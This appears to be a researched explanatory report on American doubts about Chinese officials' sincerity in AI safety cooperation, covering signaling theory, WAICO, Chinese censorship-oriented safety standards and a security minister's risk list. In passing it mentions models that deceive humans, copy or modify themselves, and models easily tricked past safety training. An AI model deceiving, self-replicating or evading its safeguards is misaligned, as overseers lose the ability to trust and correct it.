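# Why American AI researchers doubt the sincerity of Chinese officials on AI safety cooperation

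## What is doubted, by whom, and how much is known about it

The United States and China develop most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some scientists in both countries warn that people could lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down such systems, which researchers call loss of control. Such a failure could spread across borders, so proposals to prevent it usually involve cooperation between the two governments. Chinese officials say they want to cooperate, but many Americans who work on AI doubt that they are sincere.

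The Chinese statements come from senior leaders. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a short document that called for AI to always remain under human control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that the wording echoed a document from a science ministry committee two years earlier, and that Xi's initiative showed the Communist Party's top leadership endorsed it. At the Davos forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "disorderly competition" in AI and of a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people neglect. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*, no one had applied both phrases to international AI competition before.

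Xi returned to the subject in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how humans can get along with thinking machines, as People's Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reported. He also said that AI must always be under human control. *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, puts that demand in the same sentence as a call for countries to jointly oppose "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI. Chinese officials usually aim this complaint at US export controls, which restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. An American can read the sentence as a warning about dangerous machines or as a trade grievance, and it may well be both.

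On the American side, the prevailing assumption is that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks is impossible, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg opinion column (Thorbecke, 2026). Not all laboratory leaders share it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that a deal between the two presidents would not be hard and would need about one page. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) responds, "If only." At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

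None of these remarks is quite an accusation of insincerity. Someone can think an agreement is unachievable because inspectors could not count the chips, or because no American president would sign it, without having an opinion about what Xi believes. The doubt about sincerity has to be stated more precisely before anyone can test it.

### Five questions inside one word

Doubts about Chinese officials' sincerity on AI safety may concern any of five things: whether the officials believe the risk is real, whether they mean the same risk as the Americans they are talking to, whether they would give something up to reduce it, whether they can commit the Chinese state, and whether China would keep an agreement it had signed. A person can doubt any one of these without doubting most of the others.

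The first doubt is whether Chinese officials believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report from Beijing by the journalist Lily Kuo, contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an AI that nobody can stop with a response that could seem simple in Beijing: cut the power, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. An official who thinks this way might regulate AI strictly, have full authority to negotiate and honour a treaty, yet still not expect the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

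Another doubt concerns what Chinese officials mean by "safety." China's first AI regulations, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out safety evaluations. Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic or social rights. The regulators plainly cared about this and imposed real burdens on companies to achieve it. A critic can accept their conviction and effort and still say they were working on a different problem. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and calls key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies."

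Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers discussing AI often repeat a long-standing Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Someone who accepts that phrase can fear loss of control in the same sense an American researcher does and still refuse to slow down. American laboratory heads who would prefer a slower pace also keep building, and few of their colleagues conclude from this that their fear is fake.

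A speaker's authority depends on their office. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials wanted a joint working group whose members had both technical expertise and the power to negotiate, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Asking for both makes sense only if a person can have one without the other. A Chinese computer scientist, for example, may be entirely convinced of the danger but have no power to make promises for the government.

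The remaining doubt is about reliability, or whether China would keep an agreement it had signed. In the opinion piece *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, treats restraint as rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A government might sign in good faith and break the agreement five years later, after a change of leaders or a technical breakthrough. Someone who doubts that China would keep its word in such a case is predicting what it would do, without accusing anyone of lying today.

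The five answers need not agree, so "sincere" and "insincere" are poor labels for a whole government. An official who finds the talk of rogue AI silly could still follow an agreement strictly if China would lose something it wanted more by breaking it. Wagman relies on that possibility when she argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, since she thinks the two countries will never trust each other. But an official who fully believes the warnings could be the first to cheat if he thought the Americans were about to.

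### One Chinese word for safety and security

Part of the trouble over meaning comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety (freedom from accidents) or security (protection from threats, including threats to the state). The context often doesn't show which one the speaker means. In discussions of AI, the word can refer to the risk of a model escaping human control, hackers breaking into one, or a chatbot contradicting the official account of Party history. Sheehan and some other analysts therefore write "safety/security" when they cannot tell which is meant.

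Translators have to choose between "safe" and "secure" for *anquan*, and an English reader sees only their choice. For years, senior Chinese leaders repeated a formula about making AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable. An American engineer who reads "safe and controllable" thinks of technical research on making a model do what its developers intend. Sheehan judges that the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Xinhua's English summary of Xi's speech in Shanghai uses "secure" for what is almost certainly the same word.

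Context can sometimes narrow the meaning of an ambiguous statement. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of top Party leaders that produces a blueprint for economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appeared in a passage on disasters and public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while the Party's worries about AI-generated content appeared in a different section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though which threats remained unclear. Readers can therefore rule out censorship, the narrowest interpretation, but can't establish the one that American safety researchers hope for.

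### Why statements alone persuade so few people

A sincere official and an insincere one can both say that AI must stay under human control. Neither gives anything up by saying so, so a listener learns little about which of the two is speaking. Game theorists call this kind of statement cheap talk. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) describes the general problem that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know when others are aware that they have a reason to misrepresent it. China has such reasons, since it wants access to chips and a role in writing international AI rules, and talk of safety might help it get either.

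The standard remedy is a costly signal, an act that an insincere party would find too expensive to imitate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give the example of a government that mobilises troops in a crisis. Mobilisation is expensive, so it tells an opponent something that a threatening speech would not. Following Quek, they distinguish four kinds of cost:

- Tying hands raises the price of breaking a promise later. A leader can do this by making the promise in public, where voters or other governments can punish a breach.
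- A sunk cost falls at the start, whatever happens afterwards.
- Installment costs keep falling due for as long as the commitment lasts.
- A reducible cost also falls at the start, but the sender can recover part of it through later conduct.

Xi's public position on human control is at best a weak case of tied hands, a commitment that is hard to back out of, because no Chinese election or court could hold him to it. A national laboratory that tested frontier models for dangerous behaviour would be a sunk cost, paid up front. Rules that delayed the release of Chinese models until they passed the tests would impose installment costs, which continue over time. The laboratory alone might be weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, since an insincere government would also want one if its work helped Chinese companies build better models.

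Patell and Guest examined the reverse problem, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Their reasoning applies to China with little change. A government's promise not to abuse such a lead is reassuring only if the penalty for breaking it would exceed the expected gain, even for an aggressive government that is pretending to be restrained. Powerful AI might make that gain enormous, while the penalty remains what it usually is in diplomacy, some loss of reputation. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions change because leaders who mean well today may be replaced, or may want different things once they hold much more power. China therefore cannot fully resolve doubts about its future intentions by signaling its current ones.

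Americans debating this question tend to overlook that reassurance is difficult for honest governments too, because it usually requires them to give up some ability to protect themselves. A China that really feared losing control of AI might therefore hesitate over the same steps that a cynical China would refuse. Taking such a step would be strong evidence that Beijing is sincere, but declining to take it would be much weaker evidence of bad faith, and not proof.

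Companies also make official intentions harder to judge. In a brief on how governments can reveal their intentions in AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that private firms lead much of the innovation and may have different motives from their governments. An outsider therefore cannot simply infer what the Party wants from a Chinese company's decision to sign or ignore a safety pledge.

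Statements meant for foreigners are easier to dismiss as a show than statements foreigners were never likely to hear. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources. Many are speeches to audiences in China that were not promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to have been performances for Washington. But the speakers were scientists, and their candour in Chinese does not show that officials are sincere when they speak in Geneva or New York.

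### Who speaks for China, and in what setting

Diplomats sort meetings by who attends them. In official talks, government representatives meet and can in principle bind their states. Track 1.5 meetings mix officials with private experts, which lets the officials try out ideas without committing to them. Track 2 meetings include only private experts. The best-known Track 2 series on this subject is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which senior Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements on the risks of frontier AI and on red lines for developers.

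A scientist at an unofficial (Track 2) meeting can speak more freely than a diplomat, so what he says is better evidence of belief, at least his own, but poor evidence of official backing. This matters because by the middle of September 2026 the two governments had held only one round of official AI talks, in 2024. An American researcher who heard Chinese views first-hand in the period after those talks would mostly have heard them from other researchers, perhaps including co-authors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) shows that American AI safety researchers have for years written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country.

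"Chinese officials" is itself a loose term. Several bodies speak about AI, and they have different jobs:

- The foreign ministry handles diplomacy and the United Nations. It also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body with its seat in Shanghai. On the day of Xi's speech, the ministry said it would push for WAICO to start work early, according to a headline carried beside CRI's *시진핑 주석, 인공지능이 인류의 통제 아래 있도록 해야* (2026), a report by the Korean service of China's state radio.
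- The commerce ministry runs China's own export controls and answers American ones. It meets AI mainly as a matter of trade.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote the country's first AI regulations and has led on AI standards. China Media Project places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, which helps to explain why content weighs so heavily in its idea of *anquan*.
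- The science ministry funds and guides research. Its expert committee published the 2021 norms that called for AI to remain under human control, and one of its vice ministers, the former AI researcher Wu Zhaohui, represented China at the British AI Safety Summit in 2023.
- The state security ministry is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. Its concern with AI is mostly about spies, leaked data and threats to the state.

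Some policy advisers work outside the ministries. Sheehan observes that senior academics often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, while company heads have less. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is probably China's most respected computer scientist. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, chairs the committee that produced the 2021 norms. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. All three are prominent in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes them as key policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who work to get an idea adopted by government.

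An American who has listened to Yao and one who has read the internet regulator's standards can form opposite impressions of China, even if both report accurately what they heard or read. Sheehan adds that several Chinese state bodies compete to lead on AI governance, so the disagreement is partly among those bodies.

### What surveys have measured

Nobody has a good figure for how many American AI researchers hold these doubts. The nearest measurement is a survey from September and October 2019 of 524 researchers who had a paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They reported how far they trusted various organisations to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest. They placed high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Chinese technology companies, as well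 as in national militaries and Facebook.

These answers predate ChatGPT, the American chip controls of 2022 and Xi's mention of human control in a global initiative. The respondents worked in many countries, so the overall results do not describe American opinion alone. Trusting Alibaba or Tencent to serve the public also differs from believing a Chinese diplomat. Facebook ranked near the bottom, which suggests that much of the distrust had little to do with China.

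More recent interviews with AI researchers dealt with AI that automates AI research, not with the sincerity of Chinese officials. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading American laboratories and from universities. They had invited 182, found some participants through personal recommendation, and note that the sample was not random. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Participants were divided on whether governments should set red lines, and a researcher at a frontier company thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following such rules. This doubt is about verification, the ways to check that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its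 word, and would apply to a rival laboratory in California as much as to the Chinese government.

Only one passage in the study is about what people in China believe. A professor from China told the interviewers that people there do not think an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, is possible, or think it is years away, and that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications. Field and colleagues call their international evidence speculative. It concerns researchers and companies, and none of it is directly about officials.

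In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts on questions closer to the point. Brandt and Segal report the results in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. The respondents saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules on AI, though Brandt and Segal call that prospect dim. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The views of these foreign policy experts do not show what people who train AI models think.

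No known survey covers whether AI researchers or laboratory staff, American or otherwise, think Chinese officials are sincere about AI safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese AI experts about which risks they believe in and how to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority. The proposed survey would not cover the experts' views of the other country's government.

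The remaining evidence is mostly public statements, and most of these come from a narrow group. When CBS News covered the subject in September 2026 (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*), it turned to analysts. Opinion pages publish columnists and fellows of policy schools. Among those who build AI, reporters mainly quote chief executives. The team that ran a 2025 survey of AI researchers complained of the same pattern on other topics, saying that the field's wide range of views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025).

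It is hard to say in which direction this biases the evidence. Executives have a motive to stress Chinese bad faith, because if China will not stop racing, they have a reason not to stop either. Thorbecke notes that they often give this reason, though Altman's one-page deal suggests the opposite bias. Policy analysts know more about China than most engineers do, and some AI insiders readily say that they are not experts on the country. But analysts work in a debate that *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes as often partisan and poorly grounded in data. Research scientists who have never written about China may be more or less trusting than either group. The reasons for doubt are recorded in some detail, but one can only guess how many American researchers find them convincing.

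## The view that the statements serve other aims

Critics say China could use talk of AI safety to gain influence over international AI rules and support in poorer countries, get US export controls loosened, slow or embarrass the United States, and gain time to catch up. Most people who make this case in print are policy analysts or commentators, and few build AI.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Chinese sources. In September 2025 China's internet regulator released a second version of its AI safety framework, which used phrases familiar to safety researchers abroad. China Media Project drew attention to an official expert commentary that said the framework would win foreign trust in the safety of Chinese AI, "laying the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally." Alex Colville, the project's researcher, traces this priority back to 2017, when the State Council's national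 AI plan put China's international standing first among the benefits of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. He expects "China first, not safety first." Colville grants that some Chinese scientists may want cooperation for safety's sake, but he doubts that they can sway a government with other priorities.

The commentary is evidence that the framework does not come purely from concern about safety, but it is much weaker evidence that the concern is absent. A regulator who wants companies to accept safety rules has to tell them what they will get in return, and foreign customers are an obvious benefit. An American safety team might cite the same benefit when asking for a bigger budget.

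### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Critics have documented the first aim, influence over the rules, better than the other three. Their main evidence is WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 together with a thirteen-point plan for AI governance. The proposal had few practical details, and the Carnegie Endowment reads it as a sign that China means to shape the global rules. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), an account by China's foreign ministry, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

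The first signers included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The full list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes no European Union member and no country other than China with a leading frontier developer. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) criticizes China for putting "World" in the name and leaving out the United States, although the agreement allows any state to apply.

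Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, went through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and its stated purposes include wider access to AI, a "non-discriminatory environment" for developing it, and joint action on its risks. WAICO is supposed to serve these purposes by matching members that need AI products with members that supply them, helping countries build up their skills, aligning national rules and technical standards, encouraging open-source development and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, test a model before release or limit the size of the models anyone trains.

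A council of all WAICO members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes could pass a decision. Members pay dues on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and the organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals or earn it from projects. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually write binding principles and bring them into UN debates. It needs only three ratifications to start work. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that this was the first ratification, that WAICO had 38 founding members by then, and that it was still preparing for full operation.

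People who are not American hawks also see ambition in this. The Chinese business news outlet Caixin Global says in *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) that the launch underscores Beijing's wish to lead on global AI standards. For *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the Bratislava research institute CEIAS asked several experts whose interests WAICO serves. One of them, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, expects members to get used to China's approach there and then promote it in more important forums. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also warn that China is exporting its model of AI governance, which they fear will harm free speech.

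Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the institute, is less sure that WAICO will set many rules. So far it seems to her mostly to bring together things China already does with individual countries. She thinks it may serve China more by building a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN and by opening markets for Chinese AI. She also thinks Chinese norms might spread through the infrastructure and models rather than through documents.

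China has made specific offers to poorer countries. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, mentions 5,000 training places for developing countries. Blablová also mentions cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Cronin, in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, sees such help as a way to make countries dependent, because those that build on Chinese chips, cloud services and models will find it hard to leave. Washington has made the offer more attractive by stepping back. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, predicted that American contempt for global AI governance would increase China's influence in international bodies, though those bodies might matter less.

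### Rules that help sell models

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026), published in May 2026 on the national security site War on the Rocks, makes a commercial version of the argument. Wong and Fedasiuk are policy analysts at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Fedasiuk used to advise the State Department on China. They start from the premise that a country gives its own companies an advantage when it writes technical standards. China's domestic rules specify which data a model may learn from, what it may say and how its developer must register it. They argue that China's proposals abroad echo those rules when they call for "high-quality" data and for respect for national sovereignty and political systems.

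Wong and Fedasiuk then explain how the rules could spread to other countries. China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and has worked on translating its technical standards for use in Southeast Asia. A ministry that uses Huawei servers and Chinese consultants may also find it easiest to adopt Chinese-style regulation.

Chinese models would already comply with such rules. An American company would have to build a separate version for each country, stay out of the market, or suppress answers that Beijing dislikes. Google faced this choice in China, where it censored its search results from 2006 and withdrew in 2010. In 2018, its employees protested against a plan to return. Wong and Fedasiuk expect the problem to be worse for generative AI, because removing links from search results is easier than controlling what a model writes. They see an early example in the European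 Union, where Apple delayed AI features and Meta held back some of its models because of regulation.

Most of this is a forecast, and the two small countries with joint standards are weak evidence for it. Rules can also help Chinese exporters and still come from people who believe in them. European rules raise costs for American companies too, but that does not mean the regulators in Brussels were pretending to care about the problems they regulated.

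Wong and Fedasiuk don't base their case on insincerity. They allow that China's engagement may have been "more performative than substantive" and argue that it earns China diplomatic credit anyway. Their commercial warning would still apply even if every official in Beijing were sincerely worried about rogue AI. They also want the United States to join these forums and use them to advance its own interests, which is much of what they accuse China of doing.

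### Chips, delay and catching up

The second alleged aim is to loosen export controls, and the evidence for it lies mostly in the wording of Chinese proposals. Export controls discriminate by design, so a state that joins WAICO endorses a purpose that is hard to reconcile with them. Simon (2025), writing in the state newspaper China Daily, recounts that Premier Li warned against a few countries or companies monopolising AI when he proposed the organisation. Xi has also complained about "overstretching" national security, and China has made requests about chips at official talks. A suspicious American could conclude from all this that China means to trade safety cooperation for hardware. China indisputably wants the chips, but the critics still have to show that it would lose interest in safety once it had them.

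Some Americans make a harsher accusation, that Beijing uses fear of AI to hold back American companies. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* says that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Senator Bernie Sanders. Wong and Fedasiuk mention that two Chinese experts involved in Beijing's AI governance work spoke by video at a public panel that Sanders hosted on Capitol Hill in April 2026, but that contact falls far short of orchestrating a campaign.

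The last aim, gaining time, follows from China's position in the race. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. It adds that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming at human-level general AI. If so, a limit on the most powerful models would hurt China less than it would hurt the United States. China would then give up little by appealing for restraint, and might benefit from it.

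Events in September 2026 were an unusually direct test of these last two accusations. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow how fast they improve their models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. A government that wanted American AI to slow down would have had good reason to welcome this. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that China's foreign ministry instead dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook." Shortly before Xi's visit, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. This is Trump's account of China's position, but it fits the ministry's response. The two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development.

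Beijing's attack on Amodei's plan for a slowdown doesn't quite rule out the idea that China wants time to catch up. A slowdown helps the side that is behind only if that side can keep moving, and a coordinated one might freeze the gap instead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes the plan as a way to protect the American lead. Beijing may have wanted a pause on other terms. Still, anyone who believes that Chinese safety talk is meant to slow the United States has to explain why Beijing attacked the most prominent American proposal to slow down.

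### A sceptic who wrote as a Chinese reader

In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, writing as a Chinese reader, made a different form of the argument to an online audience interested in AI safety. Beijing had just published draft rules for generative AI, and some Western readers took them as a sign that China might accept a treaty to limit the technology. The writer called the document public relations, the kind of agreeable list that Beijing puts out after international events. He reported that people in China were ignoring it and talking about how badly Baidu's chatbot compared with ChatGPT. He argued that even strict domestic rules would be little evidence of willingness to accept a treaty, since a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without wanting to give up nuclear weapons.

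He also warned against reading too much into what Chinese scientists say. He wrote that they have learned which words Western colleagues want to see because they need those words to get papers published. His examples were "diversity", "inclusion" and "no conflict of interest", so he was describing academic etiquette in general, and he gave no example of a scientist faking a fear of AI. His remark was about researchers and would apply to officials only by analogy.

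Several readers disputed the post. One objected that it cited almost no evidence, not even a Chinese newspaper, and argued that regulating nuclear power at home is some sign of willingness to control weapons. Another, who had left China years earlier, replied that the country is too big for everyone to share one attitude, and mentioned an interview on AI safety in a Chinese magazine that had drawn more than 100,000 views and only friendly comments. A Westerner who had done business in China thought that its leaders, many of them trained as engineers, might follow a technical argument about AI risk better than Western politicians do. The author fully agreed with that comment, although it seems inconsistent with the rest of his post.

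The most useful exchange was about whether motives matter. One reader argued that the Party could support a ban on large new models because it saw them as a threat to stability, and that a treaty would work as well for that reason as for any other. The author answered that China wanted to win the race, so stopping would mean losing. A third reader asked why Beijing had then drafted rules that would make large models harder to train. These were the impressions of a few people on a forum, in a year when Chinese models were much further behind than they are now. But the third reader's question is a good one because it compares a supposed motive with something the government did.

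### From motive to insincerity

Chinese state media reason about Americans in the same way. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) noted that the executives who wanted a slower pace were still buying computing power and preparing to sell shares, and concluded that they really wanted to keep control of the market. Qi quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in the same remark that laboratories should be accountable for what they build and that America must stay ahead of China. If serving another aim were enough to make a statement insincere, both American and Chinese statements about AI safety would be insincere.

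Suppose, for illustration, that an official who fears loss of control would give a speech about it 95 percent of the time, and one without that fear would give it 90 percent of the time, because the speech is useful either way. A listener who thought the official was 50 percent likely to have the fear should raise that estimate only to about 51 percent after hearing the speech. To lower it, the listener would need evidence that the government did something a worried government would have avoided.

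WAICO's membership drive doesn't show whether Chinese officials are sincere, because a government that feared AI would also want influence over the rules and as many countries as possible to follow them. The content of those rules could be better evidence. Blablová mentions studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier than Western ones to trick into ignoring their safety training. If WAICO adopted testing standards that those models struggled to pass, it would be hard to dismiss the standards as marketing.

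The critics have a better argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the Bratislava discussion, says China's strategy is to make such models the world's default, and that Xi used his July 2026 speech to promote open-source AI. Colville points out that Xi's public promises of open-source cooperation make a reversal very unlikely. A developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a government whose first concern was dangerous AI would surely want to keep the option of holding one back. But some Western researchers sincerely defend open release on safety grounds.

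China's desire for chips is weak evidence of whether its officials are sincere, since a government that feared AI would want them as much as a cynical one. Refusing to take a precaution that protected its own population until Washington relaxed the controls would be stronger evidence of insincerity. But even a sincere government might bargain hard over steps that mostly protected others.

Beijing's response to Amodei's proposal counts against the charge that China wants to slow the United States, but it also weakens the case that Beijing is sincere. A government that seriously feared losing control of AI might have welcomed the proposal, or at least asked for details. Distrust of Amodei could explain the response whichever motive Beijing has, because Chinese commentators saw his proposal as a plan to keep China behind.

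The suspicion that China is trying to gain time leads to the clearest prediction of the four. A government that was stalling would lose interest in limits as its models caught up, while one that was afraid would press harder for them. Chinese models still trail American ones, so nobody can test this yet.

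## The view that officials mean something else by safety

Other sceptics accept that Chinese officials are sincere about AI safety, but think they mean protecting social order and the Party's control of information. By that standard, a chatbot that refuses to discuss Taiwan is safe. Most of the people who argue this in print are analysts of China and of technology policy. At least one American laboratory leader has taken the opposite view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

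### What Chinese standards ask of a model

In July 2025 China Media Project quoted Clark's sentence and said the belief "deserves caution." Its researcher Alex Colville was also answering Sheehan and his Carnegie Endowment colleague Scott Singer. Sheehan thought officials were starting to use *anquan* to include catastrophic risks. Singer saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers on the need for safeguards, based on an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei, had signed in December 2024.

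The signatories promised to test their models, partly by red-teaming, which means asking a model awkward questions to see whether it answers safely. Colville looked for the definition of a safe answer in standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025, which list 31 main risks. Some of these match international practice, but the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must filter their training data, keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month.

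Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard show how broadly these headings can apply. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write the questions. To pass, a model has to recognise that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that the democratisation of Taiwan undermines national unity, that academic research or public art can be a form of extremism, and that a poor opinion of China abroad can be a national security risk.

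Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories contributed to the standard, and work on it had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew the standard was coming when they signed. Colville infers that it is probably a fair guide to what they understood by "safety and security." They also had little choice about following it, since no company can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the regulator and meeting its standards.

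Finally, Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 named none and produced stock statements about the government's care for the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some Uyghur programmes and some government-sponsored ones, and praised official efforts. On a question about Taiwan, GLM-4.5 denied that any democratisation process existed there. Colville reached the DeepSeek model through an outside service, OpenRouter, which suggests that the evasion comes from the model and not only from a filter on DeepSeek's own app.

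Two questions are a very small test, but together with the standards they leave little doubt that Chinese AI safety rules include political censorship. It is harder to tell from this evidence whether the rules cover much else. The argument is weakest where it moves from the standard to the pledge, because companies that helped write content rules could still have meant more than content control when they promised to guard against catastrophe.

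An earlier Chinese document supports both sides. In 2024 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards issued security requirements for generative AI, a forerunner of the 2025 standard. According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, these told companies to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. An American researcher would describe loss of control in much the same words. The same requirements also contained passages on socialist values, and these political passages were far more exact. A company had to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. A breach of that rule would be much easier to prove than a lack of caution about self-replication.

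The internet regulator is also only one part of the government. An interviewee told China Media Project in 2024 that China's leaders used to see AI governance mainly as managing public opinion, which they could leave to that regulator, but had begun to see it as a question of national power. If so, the standards are a better guide to the regulator's priorities than to Xi's.

### The security minister's list

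On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay on AI in the internet regulator's magazine. It came out days after a wave of American warnings about human extinction. The Chinese financial site JRJ set out the six risks he named, in his order:

1. Political security. "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
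2. Cyberattacks. AI finds software flaws and writes malware faster, so attacks need less skill and money. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign intelligence services use AI to collect Chinese data, and careless Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products.
4. Technology monopoly. Certain countries invoke national security to restrict exports and keep others behind.
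5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions leave it unclear who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
6. Warfare. AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a central one.

The six do not include loss of control or a biological weapon made with AI's help. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay does not mention human extinction. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used the American models against China.

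Channing Lee, who works on global partnerships at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, calls the essay the clearest evidence for her reading of Chinese policy. Lee thinks Americans argue about safety against speed, or how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them. In China, she says, the argument is about control against speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator want to keep control of information and data, while the planning and industry ministries want companies, hospitals and government offices to adopt AI quickly. She finds that Chinese developers usually worry less about future capabilities than about politically sensitive output that could put them out of business.

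Chen's remedies fit this account. He wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but he did not want to slow down. He calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" in the essay's opening (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

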